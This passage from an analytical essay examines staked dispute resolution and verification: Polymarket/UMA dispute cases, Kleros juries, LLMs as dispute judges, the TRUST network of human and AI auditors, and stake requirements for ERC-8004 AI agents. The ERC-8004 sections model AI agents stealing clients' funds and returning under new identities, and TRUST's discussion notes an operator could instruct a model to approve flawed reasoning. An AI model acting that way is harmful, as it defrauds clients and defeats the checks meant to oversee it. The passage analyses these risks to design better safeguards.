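Another market, with more than $200 million in volume, was on whether President Volodymyr Zelenskyy of Ukraine would wear a suit before July 2025. He attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, and traders disagreed over whether this was a suit. UMA's voters chose "No". *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) reports that UMA's co-founder, Hart Lambur, rejected claims of manipulation.

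In June 2026 two large disputes followed within weeks. The first was over whether Strategy, a company that holds bitcoin, would sell any before 31 May. The Defiant's *$85M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* put the sum in dispute at $85 million. The voters ruled "No", although some traders argued that the company had sold in time and only disclosed it afterwards.

In the second, traders had bet on whether the United States and Iran would reach a "permanent peace deal" by 15 June. The two governments announced a memorandum of understanding, but critics pointed out that it included a 60-day ceasefire and left major issues open. Trading in bets on that date alone exceeded $120 million, and more than 99 percent of the voting power supported "Yes" while the vote was under way, according to The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran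 peace deal* (2026). Bloomberg Tax's *Polymarket Traders Clash Over $345 Million Iran Peace Market* (2026) gives a larger figure because it includes bets on other dates.

The Iran market resolved to "Yes". CTech cites an analysis that found seven holders had 50.3 percent of the votes and all seven chose "Yes". Ynetnews' *Bettors threaten lawsuit over Polymarket's Iran deal ruling* reported that some bettors threatened to sue. *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) reports that in July a lawsuit alleged Polymarket's process for settling bets was open to manipulation.

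Disputes were still arising in December 2026. EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* describes a market on whether wallets linked to Bitcoin's unknown creator would become active that year. Challengers had disputed two "Yes" proposals, and the market was still unresolved on 6 December.

In the suit and Iran cases, unlike the Ukraine case, the wording of the question was open to argument. A near-unanimous vote on such a question may show that voters agreed about its meaning or that they could tell which side would win, and the penalty encourages both.

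### Voters with money on the result

Barron's (2026) examined a random sample of 50 Polymarket questions that UMA voters had settled over four months. In 36 of them, some voters had bet on the outcome, and in every case they voted the way they had bet. *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal analysis that found a voter with a direct financial interest in about one in five disputes. The Journal also linked at least 60 percent of active voters to Polymarket accounts. The two analyses used different samples and methods, so it is unclear how often voters have a financial interest in the disputes they settle.

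Someone who believes that the answer is "Yes" has reason both to buy "Yes" and to vote for it, so voting with one's own bet does not prove dishonesty. But the penalty can be too small to deter a dishonest vote. A voter with $100,000 staked risks $100 by voting with the minority. If a favourable ruling is worth $10,000 to that voter, a dishonest vote is profitable once it raises the chance of that ruling by more than about one percentage point. A holder with 10 percent of the votes can easily have that much influence.

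Voting power is also concentrated. In most of the disputes the Journal studied, the ten largest wallets held more than half the votes. Yellow's *Polymarket Freezes $345M Iran Bet Over One Word* cites an analysis of more than 6,400 voting addresses, in which nine held about half the voting power and were on the winning side in nearly every dispute. That record could mean that their holders judge well or that their own votes decide which answer counts as correct.

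UMA.rocks, a discussion group for voters, removed a member known as "Scout" over allegations of manipulation. Scout admitted to regularly voting on questions while holding bets on them, and told the Journal that the alternative was voters who knew nothing about the subject. The argument has some merit, because following a market closely takes time and UMA's rewards hardly pay for it.

### Safeguards and their costs

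**Secret ballots** are meant to keep voters from copying each other. In both UMA and Kleros, voters first submit their choice in coded form and reveal it later. UMA says this leads to independent decisions, but voters can still choose to disclose their votes early. Barron's describes a market that seemed to move after a voter with about 10 percent of the votes announced a "Yes" vote on the chat service Discord.

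The later reveal also proves how each person voted, which a briber needs to know to pay only those who voted as asked. A permanently secret ballot would remove that proof, but the system would need another way to decide whom to penalise. Secret voting also takes time. A UMA vote usually lasts two to four days, during which traders' money stays locked.

**Random juries and appeals** limit what a large holder can do. An attacker with 25 percent of the stake in Kleros has a 25 percent chance of filling each seat. If the first jury has three members and everyone else votes honestly, the attacker's chance of winning a majority falls with each appeal:

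| Jury size | Seats needed for a majority | Attacker's chance of a majority |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 16% |
| 7 | 4 | 7% |
| 15 | 8 | 1.7% |
| 31 | 16 | 0.13% |

Someone who bribes jurors directly has to pay twice as many after each appeal. The honest party also has to pay for larger juries and wait longer for a ruling, so an appeal over a small sum may not be worthwhile. Appeals help an attacker who holds most of the stake. With 60 percent of it, the attacker's chance of controlling a majority of the jury rises from 65 percent with three jurors to about 87 percent with 31. Appeals also offer little protection against a conditional bribe that every juror accepts, since the briber still pays nothing.

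**Augur's fork** is a response to a dishonest majority. In Augur, an older prediction market, people dispute an answer by staking on a different one. If a dispute grows large enough, Augur splits its token into a version for each answer, and every holder chooses one. As with EigenLayer's EIGEN token, the dishonest holders lose only if everyone else abandons the dishonest version. Kleros can also fork as a last resort.

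A fork makes all holders deal with a dispute that may not concern them, and it delays other markets. Liu and colleagues add that the fall in a token's value is unrelated to what the attacker gained from a particular market and compensates none of the victims. *SoK* also warns that an attack that lowers the token's price makes the next attack cheaper.

**Independent review** could penalise a winning majority. Liu and colleagues propose that anyone who thinks a vote was wrong can post a bond and appeal to a trusted reviewer. If the reviewer agrees, the voters who supported the false answer lose their stake to the traders they harmed. For this to deter manipulation, the stake needed to control the vote must be at least as large as the possible gain. With a gain of $650,000 and a 65 percent threshold, all voters together would have to stake at least $1 million.

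An attacker with $650,000 of stake would lose only $650 if winning voters could be slashed at UMA's rate. The proposal therefore needs much heavier slashing as well as a reviewer.

Liu and colleagues tested the idea on data from 3,029 disputed Polymarket questions. In 24 of them, the possible gain exceeded the stake needed to control UMA's vote. For 99 percent of the others, paying voters a total of about $120 would have attracted enough stake if checking cost each voter $1 on average, or about $480 if it cost $4. One forfeited $750 bond would cover either amount.

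The design needs a trusted reviewer, which token voting was supposed to avoid. It also assumes that each question has a correct answer that voters can verify. It could have helped in the Ukraine case, but a dispute over the meaning of "suit" may have no such answer.

### Language models as judges

Wen and colleagues tested whether language models could replace UMA's voters. They gave five models web access and asked them to settle 259 disputed Polymarket questions, using only information from before UMA's decision. Each model answered each question three times, and its most common answer counted.

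| Model | Agreement with UMA's ruling |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.6% |
| Qwen Max | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.0% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 71.4% |

These figures measure agreement with UMA, not accuracy, so a model that answered "No" to the Ukraine question would be marked wrong. The models were also only told to ignore later information, so some may have found reports of the outcome. Wen and colleagues do not report how often a fixed answer such as "No" would have agreed with UMA, which makes the 90 percent figure harder to interpret. The models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

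The same models were poor at predicting disputes. Given only the rules of a market, the best of four was right 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes arise mostly from events and conflicting reports, and are hard to predict from the wording of the rules.

*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* develops a system in which several AI agents settle questions, with an escalation procedure modelled on UMA's. Both studies are research tests. On UMA itself, a token holder who consults a model still casts the vote and bears any penalty.

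Cheap models could make voters more willing to check answers. Liu and colleagues cite tests in which an AI agent's web research cost between a few cents and 20 cents per task, and they estimate that a person would cost $1 to $4. But voters who consult the same model tend to make the same mistakes. Once people know that most others rely on the model, its answer becomes the safest vote, and a voter who notices an error loses stake by voting against that answer.

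## TRUST: human and AI auditors who stake on their verdicts

TRUST is a proposed network in which programs, language models and human experts check an AI system's reasoning and vote on whether it is sound. Huang, Tan and colleagues described it in October 2025 and expanded the design in April 2026 in a second paper, also called *TRUST*. People who vote against the consensus can lose stake, as on UMA and Kleros.

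The 2026 paper begins with the example of a 58-year-old man with an irregular heartbeat, whose need for blood thinners depends on a score for his risk of stroke. Two AI models both get the correct score of 2. One applies every scoring rule properly, but the other compares the man's weight with an age limit, skips a rule, and infers high blood pressure from a kidney test even though his notes state it outright. Someone who checks only the score would approve both models, but the second could easily get the next patient wrong. Rerunning the model would not expose the problem either.

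### Splitting the reasoning and choosing auditors

TRUST first uses a language model to split the written reasoning, called a trace, into segments on five levels: goal, strategy, tactic, step and operation. If the goal is to integrate *x*²*e*^*x*, the strategy might be to integrate by parts twice. The tactics are the choices of parts, the steps are applications of the formula, and the operations are single calculations. The network also records which segments depend on which, so it can reject every segment that relies on a faulty one.

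Each auditor receives only one segment and its immediate context, which protects the AI company's secrets. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that auditors may therefore miss errors that span several segments.

Splitting up a solution can also introduce errors. In an example in the 2025 *TRUST* paper, a model correctly works out that a tunnel would have taken 180 days to build. Another model then splits up the solution, and one segment gives the answer as about 365 days. An auditor would be right to reject that segment, even though the first model didn't make the mistake.

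The network sends simple calculations to programs, most reasoning steps to language models, and the hardest or most consequential judgements to people:

| Auditor | Share of segments | Assumed error rate | Assumed malicious share | Cost per check | Can lose stake for a wrong verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 60–70% | 0% | 0% | $0.001–0.01 | No |
| Language model | 25–35% | 5% | 0% | $0.01–0.10 | No |
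| Human expert | 5–10% | 30% | Up to 10% | $1–10 | Yes |

All three kinds of auditor post a stake, but the formulas for reputation and slashing apply only to humans. The 2025 paper justifies this by calling the other auditors "verifiable, hence always correct", although it also assumes that language models are wrong 5 percent of the time. It assumes that no language model is malicious, but an operator could instruct a model to approve a client's reasoning, and TRUST has no formula for penalising that operator.

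### How the auditors vote

For each segment, the network randomly draws a committee of auditors of the appropriate kind, with chances proportional to their stakes. Auditors vote in secret to pass or fail the segment and reveal their votes later, as on UMA and Kleros. Auditors of any kind who don't reveal a vote forfeit their stake for that round.

A segment passes if at least 66 percent of the committee's votes, weighted by stake, are in favour. A larger stake gives an auditor a better chance of being selected and a vote that counts for more. An auditor with more than 34 percent of a committee's stake can block a segment alone.

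The whole trace passes only if enough of its segments pass, weighted by importance. Every segment on the path from the goal to the final answer must also pass, and no contradictions may remain.

The 66 percent threshold is a problem for human committees. Suppose five experts with equal stakes judge a sound segment. Each has a 10 percent chance of being malicious, and honest experts are wrong 30 percent of the time, so each votes correctly with probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. At least four must do so, which has a probability of

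5 × 0.63⁴ × 0.37 + 0.63⁵ ≈ 0.39.

Huang and colleagues give 84.7 percent for this example, but their formula gives 39 percent. The figure falls to 18 percent if 30 percent of the experts are malicious, a level at which results should still be correct according to the paper's abstract. Much larger committees would not solve the problem, because on average only 63 percent of their members would vote correctly.

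### Reputation, rewards and slashing

Each human auditor has a reputation *r* between 0 and 1. After every vote, the network updates it:

new *r* = (1 − *γ*) × old *r* + *γ* × (1 for agreeing with the consensus, 0 for disagreeing).

With the default *γ* of 0.1, one disagreement lowers a perfect reputation to 0.9, and ten in a row lower it to about 0.35.

An auditor who agrees with the consensus earns a reward *R*. One who disagrees earns nothing and loses a penalty *P* with probability

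*p*(*r*) = *p*_min + (*p*_max − *p*_min)(1 − *r*).

The chance of slashing is therefore *p*_min for an auditor with a perfect reputation and *p*_max for one with the worst. If an honest auditor disagrees with the consensus a fraction *ε* of the time, its average payoff per segment is

(1 − *ε*)*R* − *εP* × *p*(*r*).

In the paper's example, the reward is 6, the penalty is 8, and an honest auditor disagrees 30 percent of the time. The chance of slashing after a disagreement ranges from 35 to 50 percent:

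| Reputation | Chance of slashing after a disagreement | Honest auditor's average payoff | Average payoff from always disagreeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 3.36 | −2.80 |
| 0.7 | 39.5% | 3.25 | −3.16 |
| 0 | 50% | 3.00 | −4.00 |

These payoffs punish constant disagreement but reward laziness. Even at the highest slashing rate, an auditor who votes by tossing a coin earns an average of 1 per segment. By the 2025 paper's estimate, 70 to 85 percent of segments are correct. If the consensus is accurate, an auditor who approves everything unread would earn between 3.0 and 4.5 at that rate, while an honest auditor earns 3.0 and has to review the segments. Approving everything would also earn at least as good a reputation as honest auditing.

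Under harsher payoffs, with a reward of 1, a penalty of 4 and a slashing probability of 0.5, auditors lose money once they disagree with the consensus more than a third of the time. Auditors who toss a coin now lose money, but an honest expert who disagrees 30 percent of the time earns only 0.1 per segment. An auditor who approves everything still earns between 0.1 and 0.55.

The 2025 paper proposes planting segments with known errors, much as Truebit does with computations. If a fifth of ordinary segments are flawed, then under the first set of payoffs more than one segment in eight would have to be planted for an auditor who is right 70 percent of the time to earn more than one who approves everything. The share would have to be even higher to cover the cost of reading the segments.

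### The Safety-Profitability Theorem

Huang and colleagues prove a theorem meant to show that the network can be reliable while honest auditors profit and malicious ones lose money. The theorem assumes that auditors make mistakes independently, that the outcomes of different segments are independent, and that a malicious human always votes incorrectly. It also relies on the error rates in the first table.

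The theorem has three conditions:

- **Margin for error:** the expected weight of the passing segments in a sound trace must exceed the passing threshold by at least √(½*σ*² ln(*N*/*η*)). Here *σ*² is the variance of that weight, *N* is the expected number of traces, and *η* is the acceptable chance of wrongly rejecting any of them.
- **Profit for honest auditors:** *R* must be greater than *εPp*_max / (1 − *ε*), so that even an honest auditor with the worst reputation makes money.
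- **Loss for malicious auditors:** *p*_min must be at least *δ*/(1 − *α*), where *α* = *Pp*_max / (*R* + *Pp*_max) and *δ* sets the smallest average loss as a fraction of *P*. The example first used a *p*_min of 0.2, which was too low, so the 2026 paper raised it to 0.35.

If these conditions hold, the chance of wrongly rejecting any sound trace is at most *η*. On average, honest auditors earn money and malicious ones lose at least *δP* per segment. The chance that an honest auditor loses money or a malicious one profits falls exponentially as they judge more segments.

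The first condition mistakenly uses the variance, but the proof relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which requires the sum of the squared segment weights. That sum is at least four times as large, so the margin must be at least twice as wide. For 1,440 traces of 100 equally weighted segments, a passing threshold of 65 and a 1 percent chance of any wrongful rejection, the corrected margin is about 24. The expected number of passing segments in each sound trace would therefore have to be at least 89.

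In the paper's example, an honest auditor has less than a 1 in 10⁸⁰ chance of ending a day without a profit, and a malicious auditor has less than a 1 in 10²⁷ chance of avoiding a loss. These figures are based on a person judging one segment a minute for 24 hours, although the paper gives an expected time of minutes to hours for each human review. After 60 segments, the same formulas give upper limits of about 1 in 5,000 for the honest auditor and 7 percent for the malicious one.

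The reliability guarantee limits how often the network rejects sound reasoning, but not how often it approves flawed reasoning. It also doesn't account for the rule that every segment on the path to the answer must pass. In the committee example, a sound trace with even one human-judged segment on that path would pass at most 39 percent of the time.

The theorem also uses "correct" for a vote that matches the truth in the reliability guarantee, but for one that matches the consensus in the payoffs. The guarantee that honest auditors profit therefore depends on the consensus usually being right.

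### What the experiments tested

The 2025 paper tested TRUST on 200 samples of reasoning from MMLU-Pro, a set of questions on academic and professional subjects, with labels showing which steps were correct. To imitate corrupt auditors, the researchers flipped a share of the votes on segments:

| Votes flipped | TRUST | Majority vote of language models | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 68.7% | 67.7% |
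| 10% | 67.5% | 64.9% | 64.2% |
| 20% | 63.4% | 61.4% | 60.5% |

TRUST was the most accurate at every level, but its lead over majority voting shrank from 3.7 percentage points to 2.0, contrary to the paper's claim that the gap widens. Flipping a proportion of votes is a weaker test than an attack by auditors who choose their targets together.

Another experiment examined whether models favour their own reasoning. GPT-OSS-20B, a model from OpenAI, approved its own traces 44.4 points more often than those of another model. It was still right 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 34.1 percent for TRUST. TRUST did better than the experiment's three methods of combining models' votes, the best of which was right 30.5 percent of the time.

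In the human study, 15 doctoral students in computer science audited solutions to ten school-level maths problems. (The 2026 paper mentions 30 participants but reports the same scores.) TRUST combined the students' verdicts with those of programs and language models. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed errors and false alarms, was 0.89, compared with 0.77 for the students alone and at most 0.50 for any single model. The score fell to 0.40 when the researchers split the reasoning at random or into fixed lengths. How TRUST divides the reasoning therefore seems to matter a great deal, though ten easy problems are a very small test.

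The 2026 paper also reports a test in which auditors had to approve risky actions by AI agents. Harmful actions fell from 8.2 to 0.4 percent, and task completion rose from 67.3 to 71.8 percent. The system also repaired failed work, and the test did not isolate the effect of slashing.

The evidence on incentives comes from simulations with error rates chosen in advance, in which honest auditors gained reputation and money while malicious auditors and random guessers lost both. The guessers' losses are inconsistent with the paper's example payoffs, under which tossing a coin is profitable. Neither paper reports that any auditor staked or lost real money, so the experiments do not show whether the threat of slashing makes people more careful or honest.

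### When the auditors share a mistake

TRUST punishes auditors for disagreeing with the consensus, even when the consensus is wrong. This can reward the wrong vote even when auditors' mistakes are independent. In the committee of five experts, someone who votes to pass a sound segment matches the verdict only if at least three of the other four do the same, which happens 53 percent of the time. Someone who votes to fail it matches the verdict 84 percent of the time. When the other auditors are less accurate, rejecting everything can therefore pay better than approving everything.

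The problem is worse when auditors make the same mistakes. Suppose five language models audit a flawed segment and each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly approving it. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least four approve it is about 3 in 100,000. If all five always err on the same segments, the chance is 5 percent.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that several language models may make similar mistakes. They suggest using different model families, adding correlation to the formula for segments, and replacing the bounds with ones that allow for some dependence. They leave the last two as possible extensions, so the theorem still assumes independence.

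Recent measurements suggest that using different model families helps less than one might hope. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models from seven families on judging how short texts relate to each other. Together, the models provided about as much information as 2.0 to 2.5 independent votes, and the panel did not meaningfully outperform its best member. Reweighting the votes could not recover the missing information.

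AI models' errors also overlap heavily in other subjects. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) found lower correlations on everyday calculations, about 0.38 to 0.65 for the pairs of models it highlights. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap among models that share a developer or underlying design, and among more accurate models, so better AI auditors may be less independent of one another.

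*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that those that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3 percent of questions, the best single model was right on 90.5 percent, and at least one model was right on 98.4 percent. The majority was therefore wrong on about 14 percent of questions that at least one model answered correctly, and the best model was right against the majority on at least 6 percent of questions. A rule that slashed dissenters would have put those correct models at risk.

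TRUST would not slash those models, because its formula covers only humans and each of its committees contains only one kind of auditor. The same problem could still arise if most human auditors consult similar language models. Under the harsher payoffs, an independent expert who correctly disagrees with the others on 40 percent of the segments on a specialised topic loses an average of 0.2 per segment, as well as reputation. Such experts would have reason to copy the majority or leave, which would make the remaining auditors even more alike.

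Planted errors make it possible to reward an auditor who correctly disagrees with the majority, because the answer is known in advance. But they can only expose blind spots already known to whoever plants them.

### Auditors who choose when to lie

The theorem assumes that a malicious auditor always votes incorrectly, but a more careful attacker would vote honestly most of the time and lie only when it stood to gain the most. Huang and colleagues argue that reputation discourages this, secret voting prevents attackers from reacting to other votes, and random committees make it hard to target a particular trace. They acknowledge that their analysis does not cover an attacker who corrupts auditors during an audit.

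Reputation does little to deter an occasional lie. Under the paper's example payoffs, an auditor with a perfect reputation who knowingly votes against the consensus gives up a reward of 6 and has a 35 percent chance of losing 8. The average cost is 8.8, less than the reward for two correct votes. The auditor's reputation falls to 0.9 but recovers to about 0.97 after ten agreements. If an attacker bribes enough of the committee to decide the verdict, the bribed auditors lose nothing and collect the reward, as with a successful bribe on UMA.

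### Fortytwo: staking reputation instead of money

*Fortytwo* (Larin, Naumenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a network in which AI models answer questions and rank each other's answers. To join, a participant must pass tests in the subjects it claims to handle. It needs no financial deposit, but the tests take computing power, which makes it harder to create many accounts.

Each participant compares pairs of answers and briefly explains its choices. The network combines these comparisons into a ranking, giving more weight to participants with better reputations. Participants who rank answers poorly lose reputation, which reduces their influence and future rewards.

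On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, this method was right 85.9 percent of the time, compared with 68.7 percent for a majority vote of the same models. Comparing answers and explaining the choice can recover correct answers that a majority vote misses. The experiment measured accuracy and did not test whether the threat of losing reputation deters dishonesty.

Fortytwo's reputation score also depends partly on agreement with the consensus, so a participant that is right when most others are wrong can still lose reputation. Entry tests with known answers provide some independent evidence of ability. A participant that loses its reputation has wasted the computing power it used to earn it, but it forfeits no deposit that could compensate a user who relied on a false answer.

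## ERC-8004 agent markets: deposits where an identity can be abandoned

ERC-8004, a standard for registering AI agents on Ethereum and compatible blockchains, makes possible markets where registering an agent costs only a small transaction fee. A cheat in such a market can return under a new name almost at once, whereas a Fortytwo participant that loses its reputation has to spend resources passing tests again before it can return.

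### What ERC-8004 records and what it leaves out

De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, proposed the standard so that agents from different organisations could find each other and decide whom to trust. It went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. The standard defines three registries, which are public lists kept by smart contracts:

- The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file that describes its services.
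- The reputation registry stores feedback from clients.
- The validation registry stores the results of independent checks, such as rerunning an agent's work.

Each identity is a transferable token, so an owner can sell an agent together with its past ratings.

De Rossi and colleagues expected high-value tasks to rely on validators with stakes, but the standard contains no slashing rule. A later draft, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, leaves rewards and slashing to whichever service carries out the checks. It also does not cover payments. Agents can pay each other through x402, a system for sending digital dollars over the web, or use ERC-8183, a related standard under which a smart contract holds the client's money until an evaluator approves or rejects the work.

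The later draft required an agent to authorise each client before that client could rate it, and warned that fake accounts could still inflate ratings. In the version that went live, anyone except an agent's owner or operator can leave feedback.

### Few working agents and little genuine feedback

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* covers all 173,473 registrations on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base up to 13 May 2026, and the feedback that agents received there:

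| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Feedback with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as likely Sybil identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
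| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Only about 12,000 registrations, or 7 percent, have a valid file that lists a service. Many of the rest are placeholders. On Ethereum, 53 percent of agents have no link to a file, and 1 percent of the accounts own 58.5 percent of the agents. Some concentration is harmless. On Base, for example, one account linked to the platform Nookplot received 6,975 identities and passed nearly all of them to other accounts.

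The market has since grown. In October 2026 the data company ASPERN counted 941,317 registrations, possibly across more blockchains. Only 22 percent of them had a readable file.

Feedback is just as uneven. The 76 reviewers on BNB Smart Chain left an average of 387 ratings each, mostly between 70 and 80. Ratings cluster at 100 on Ethereum, and both at 100 and near zero on Base. The numbers do not always measure the same thing, because the standard sets no scale. Some reviewers rate out of 5 and others out of 100, and 730 records on Base contain revenue figures.

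The registry's own summary function takes a plain average, which one extreme value can overwhelm. The most frequently rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, but a single rating of about −155,000 would reduce that average to zero. Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would not help much, because the typical agent would still need only one more perfect rating to reach an average of 90, which would cost $0.055 on Ethereum and $0.0027 on Base.

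To look for manipulation, the researchers traced which account had first sent money to each reviewer, and flagged groups of reviewers who shared a funder. This does not prove fraud, since a company may pay the first fees of many unrelated users. But in the largest groups, reviewers also moved from agent to agent leaving the same scores and labels, which suggests automation. Among agents that also had other feedback, the flagged ratings raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum and lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

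The study does not show that anyone lost money because of a false rating. There was also little to steal, judging by x402 payments on Base, where the median agent had received $0.70 and the average agent $16.74.

The validation registry, where staked checks would appear, was not yet running on any of the three blockchains. The researchers recommend that reviewers also put a stake behind their feedback, which they would lose if someone successfully disputed it. Someone would then have to judge whether a rating was honest, which is harder than checking whether two signatures conflict.

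### How much stake would deter theft

Even with honest ratings, a good reputation can make theft more tempting. *Tempting the Agent* models an agent whose reputation attracts business. More business brings in more fees, but it also gives the agent more of other people's money to steal. After the theft, the agent can start again under a new name.

Let *v* be the value that the agent handles for clients in one period. The other quantities are:

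- *θ*, the share of that value it can steal
- *f*, its fee for honest work, as a share of *v*
- *s*, its stake, as a share of *v*
- *a*, the cost of locking up the stake for one period, as a share of the stake
- *k*, the fixed cost of starting again after a theft

A thief takes *θv*, loses the stake *sv* and pays *k*. An honest agent earns *fv* and pays *asv* to keep its stake locked up. The one-period gain from cheating is therefore

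(*θ* − *s*)*v* − *k* − (*fv* − *asv*) = [*θ* − *f* − *s*(1 − *a*)]*v* − *k*.

Cheating brings no gain if the stake is at least

*s* = [*θ* − *f* − *k*/*v*] / (1 − *a*).

Suppose an agent handles $1,000 and can steal half of it. Its fee and the cost of starting again are each 5 percent of the value handled, or $50, and capital costs 2 percent of the stake. The required stake is (0.5 − 0.05 − 0.05) / 0.98, or about 41 percent of the value handled, which is $408. A thief then keeps 500 − 408 − 50 = $42, the same as an honest agent that earns the $50 fee and pays about $8 for capital.

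The cost of starting again is fixed, so it deters small thefts much better than large ones:

| Value handled | Cost of starting again, as a share of that value | Required stake |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 50% | None |
| $200 | 25% | 20%, or $41 |
| $1,000 | 5% | 41%, or $408 |
| $10,000 | 0.5% | 45%, or $4,541 |

An agent whose business grows from $100 to $10,000 needs a larger stake, both in dollars and as a percentage of that business. If the network requires the same percentage from every account, splitting the business among several accounts does not reduce the total stake. Splitting can still reduce penalties under some of the rules studied for EigenLayer.

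The formula leaves out the cost of doing the work well. If good work cost another 2 percent of the value handled, the required stake would rise to about 43 percent. The model also assumes that the network always catches the thief. If it caught the thief only half the time, and the thief had to start again either way, the denominator would be 0.5 − *a* instead of 1 − *a*, and the required stake would be about 83 percent.

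Escrow can reduce the need for a stake by leaving less to steal. Under ERC-8183, a provider that delivers nothing should not receive the client's payment. In the $1,000 example, if escrow cut the share the agent could steal to 10 percent, the fee and the cost of starting again would deter theft. But the evaluator who releases the payment must be honest, and escrowing the fee does not protect other money the agent manages.

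### What future business adds

The 41 percent threshold is based on the payoffs from a single period, so it leaves out the future business that a thief would give up. *Tempting the Agent* accounts for this with a discount factor *β*, the value today of a dollar earned one period later. If *β* is 0.95 and the agent keeps handling $1,000 a period, its $50 fee each period is worth 50 / (1 − 0.95) = $1,000 today.

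With no stake, one theft would bring in $450 after the cost of starting again. Whether that is better than honesty depends on how much business the new identity attracts. In the model's simplest case, where the business of each identity stays constant:

| Business under a new identity | Best course after the theft | Total value of theft and what follows | Total value of staying honest |
|---|---|---|---|
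| $100 a period | Work honestly | $545 | $1,000 |
| $200 a period | Steal every period under a new name | $1,400 | $1,000 |

With $100 of business, a second theft would bring in $50 and cost $50, so the agent would do better to work honestly. With $200 of business, each new theft makes a $50 profit, and repeating the theft forever is worth more than the reputation lost by stealing.

In the $200 case, a stake of about 9 percent would keep the established agent honest. It would not deter a new agent, which would be back where it started after stealing. Only the one-period comparison matters for the new agent, and by that comparison, deterring it requires a stake of just over 20 percent, as the earlier table shows. That percentage would deter both agents, and is half of what the one-period formula requires for the established one. A smaller stake would be enough if honest newcomers could expect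 their business to grow.

The model's numerical results show a similar gap. In one example, an agent earns a 6 percent fee and can steal 70 percent of the value it handles. A stake of 30 percent or less was enough to make cheating unprofitable at every level of reputation, while the one-period formula gives a stake of about 61 percent for the largest agents.

Whether a growing reputation makes an agent more or less trustworthy depends on how much it values the future. With no stake, more business makes theft more tempting when

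*θ* > *f* / (1 − *β*).

The right-hand side is the value of all future fees on a dollar of regular business. With a 5 percent fee and a *β* of 0.95, those fees are worth 100 percent of that dollar, more than the 50 percent the agent can steal, so growth strengthens the incentive to be honest. If *β* is 0.8, because the agent sees clients rarely or plans to leave soon, future fees are worth only 25 percent, and growth increases the temptation to steal.

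The model also compares a thief who must start again with a new identity to one who keeps its old identity and a lower score. For the same cost of starting again, losing the old identity is usually the stronger deterrent, because the thief also loses the long record behind its score. The loss deters theft only if clients can connect the theft to the old identity and a new identity attracts little business.

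ERC-8004 offers weak protection on both counts. A new registration costs little, and a few cents can buy it a high rating. If starting again costs nothing, the one-period threshold in the example rises from 41 to 46 percent. Fake ratings could also bring a new identity more business, though only from clients who trust the raw scores. An agent's owner might buy an established identity instead of rebuilding a reputation.

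### How a large stake discourages honest work

A thief loses the stake once, but an honest agent pays to keep it locked up in every period. At a capital cost of 2 percent and a *β* of 0.95, each extra dollar of stake costs an honest agent 0.02 / 0.05 = $0.40 in total, less than the dollar a thief would lose. If *β* were 0.99, the cost would be $2. A larger stake would then reduce the value of honesty by more than it reduced the value of theft for an agent with far more business than a new identity could attract.

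In the model, this effect never leads an honest agent to steal, at least when reputations change very slowly. The model requires the cost of capital to be lower than the fee, so honest work is always profitable. If capital cost 12 percent a period instead of 2 percent, the one-period formula would require a stake of about 45 percent of the value handled. Locking it up would cost 5.5 percent of that value, more than the 5 percent fee. The paper defers this case to future research, but an honest agent would presumably leave the market.

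A larger stake can also lower the quality of honest work. Good work brings in future business, but that business is less profitable when each dollar of it requires more locked capital, so the agent has less reason to make an effort. *Tempting the Agent* therefore recommends the smallest stake that prevents theft. Networks could also reduce the cost to honest agents by paying interest on stakes or accepting assets that have few other uses.

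### AgentCity: making the owner pay

Another approach is to make the agent's owner harder to replace than the agent. Gong (2026) points out in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* that blockchain services often let a software-controlled account transact without the identity checks that conventional finance requires before anyone can trade. Some proposals would tie an agent's bond to a legal credential. *AgentCity*, a design by Ruan and Zhang of the NetX Foundation, records a human owner for every agent, including those created by other agents.

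Agents in AgentCity post a stake when they register, and more money is locked for each task. They start with a reputation of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. After each task, the network moves an agent's reputation towards the score for that task, much as TRUST does after each vote. AgentCity's human founders set the rate at which it moves.

Agents then bid for tasks, and the network ranks each bid by

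0.6 × reputation × fit with the task + 0.4 × (1 − price / budget).

An established agent with a reputation of 0.9 and a perfect fit scores 0.74 if it asks for half the budget. A newcomer with the same fit scores only 0.70 even if it offers to work for free. This gap discourages agents from abandoning a good reputation, but it also makes it hard for honest newcomers to find work. Reputation also moves pay between 25 percent below and 25 percent above the normal rate.

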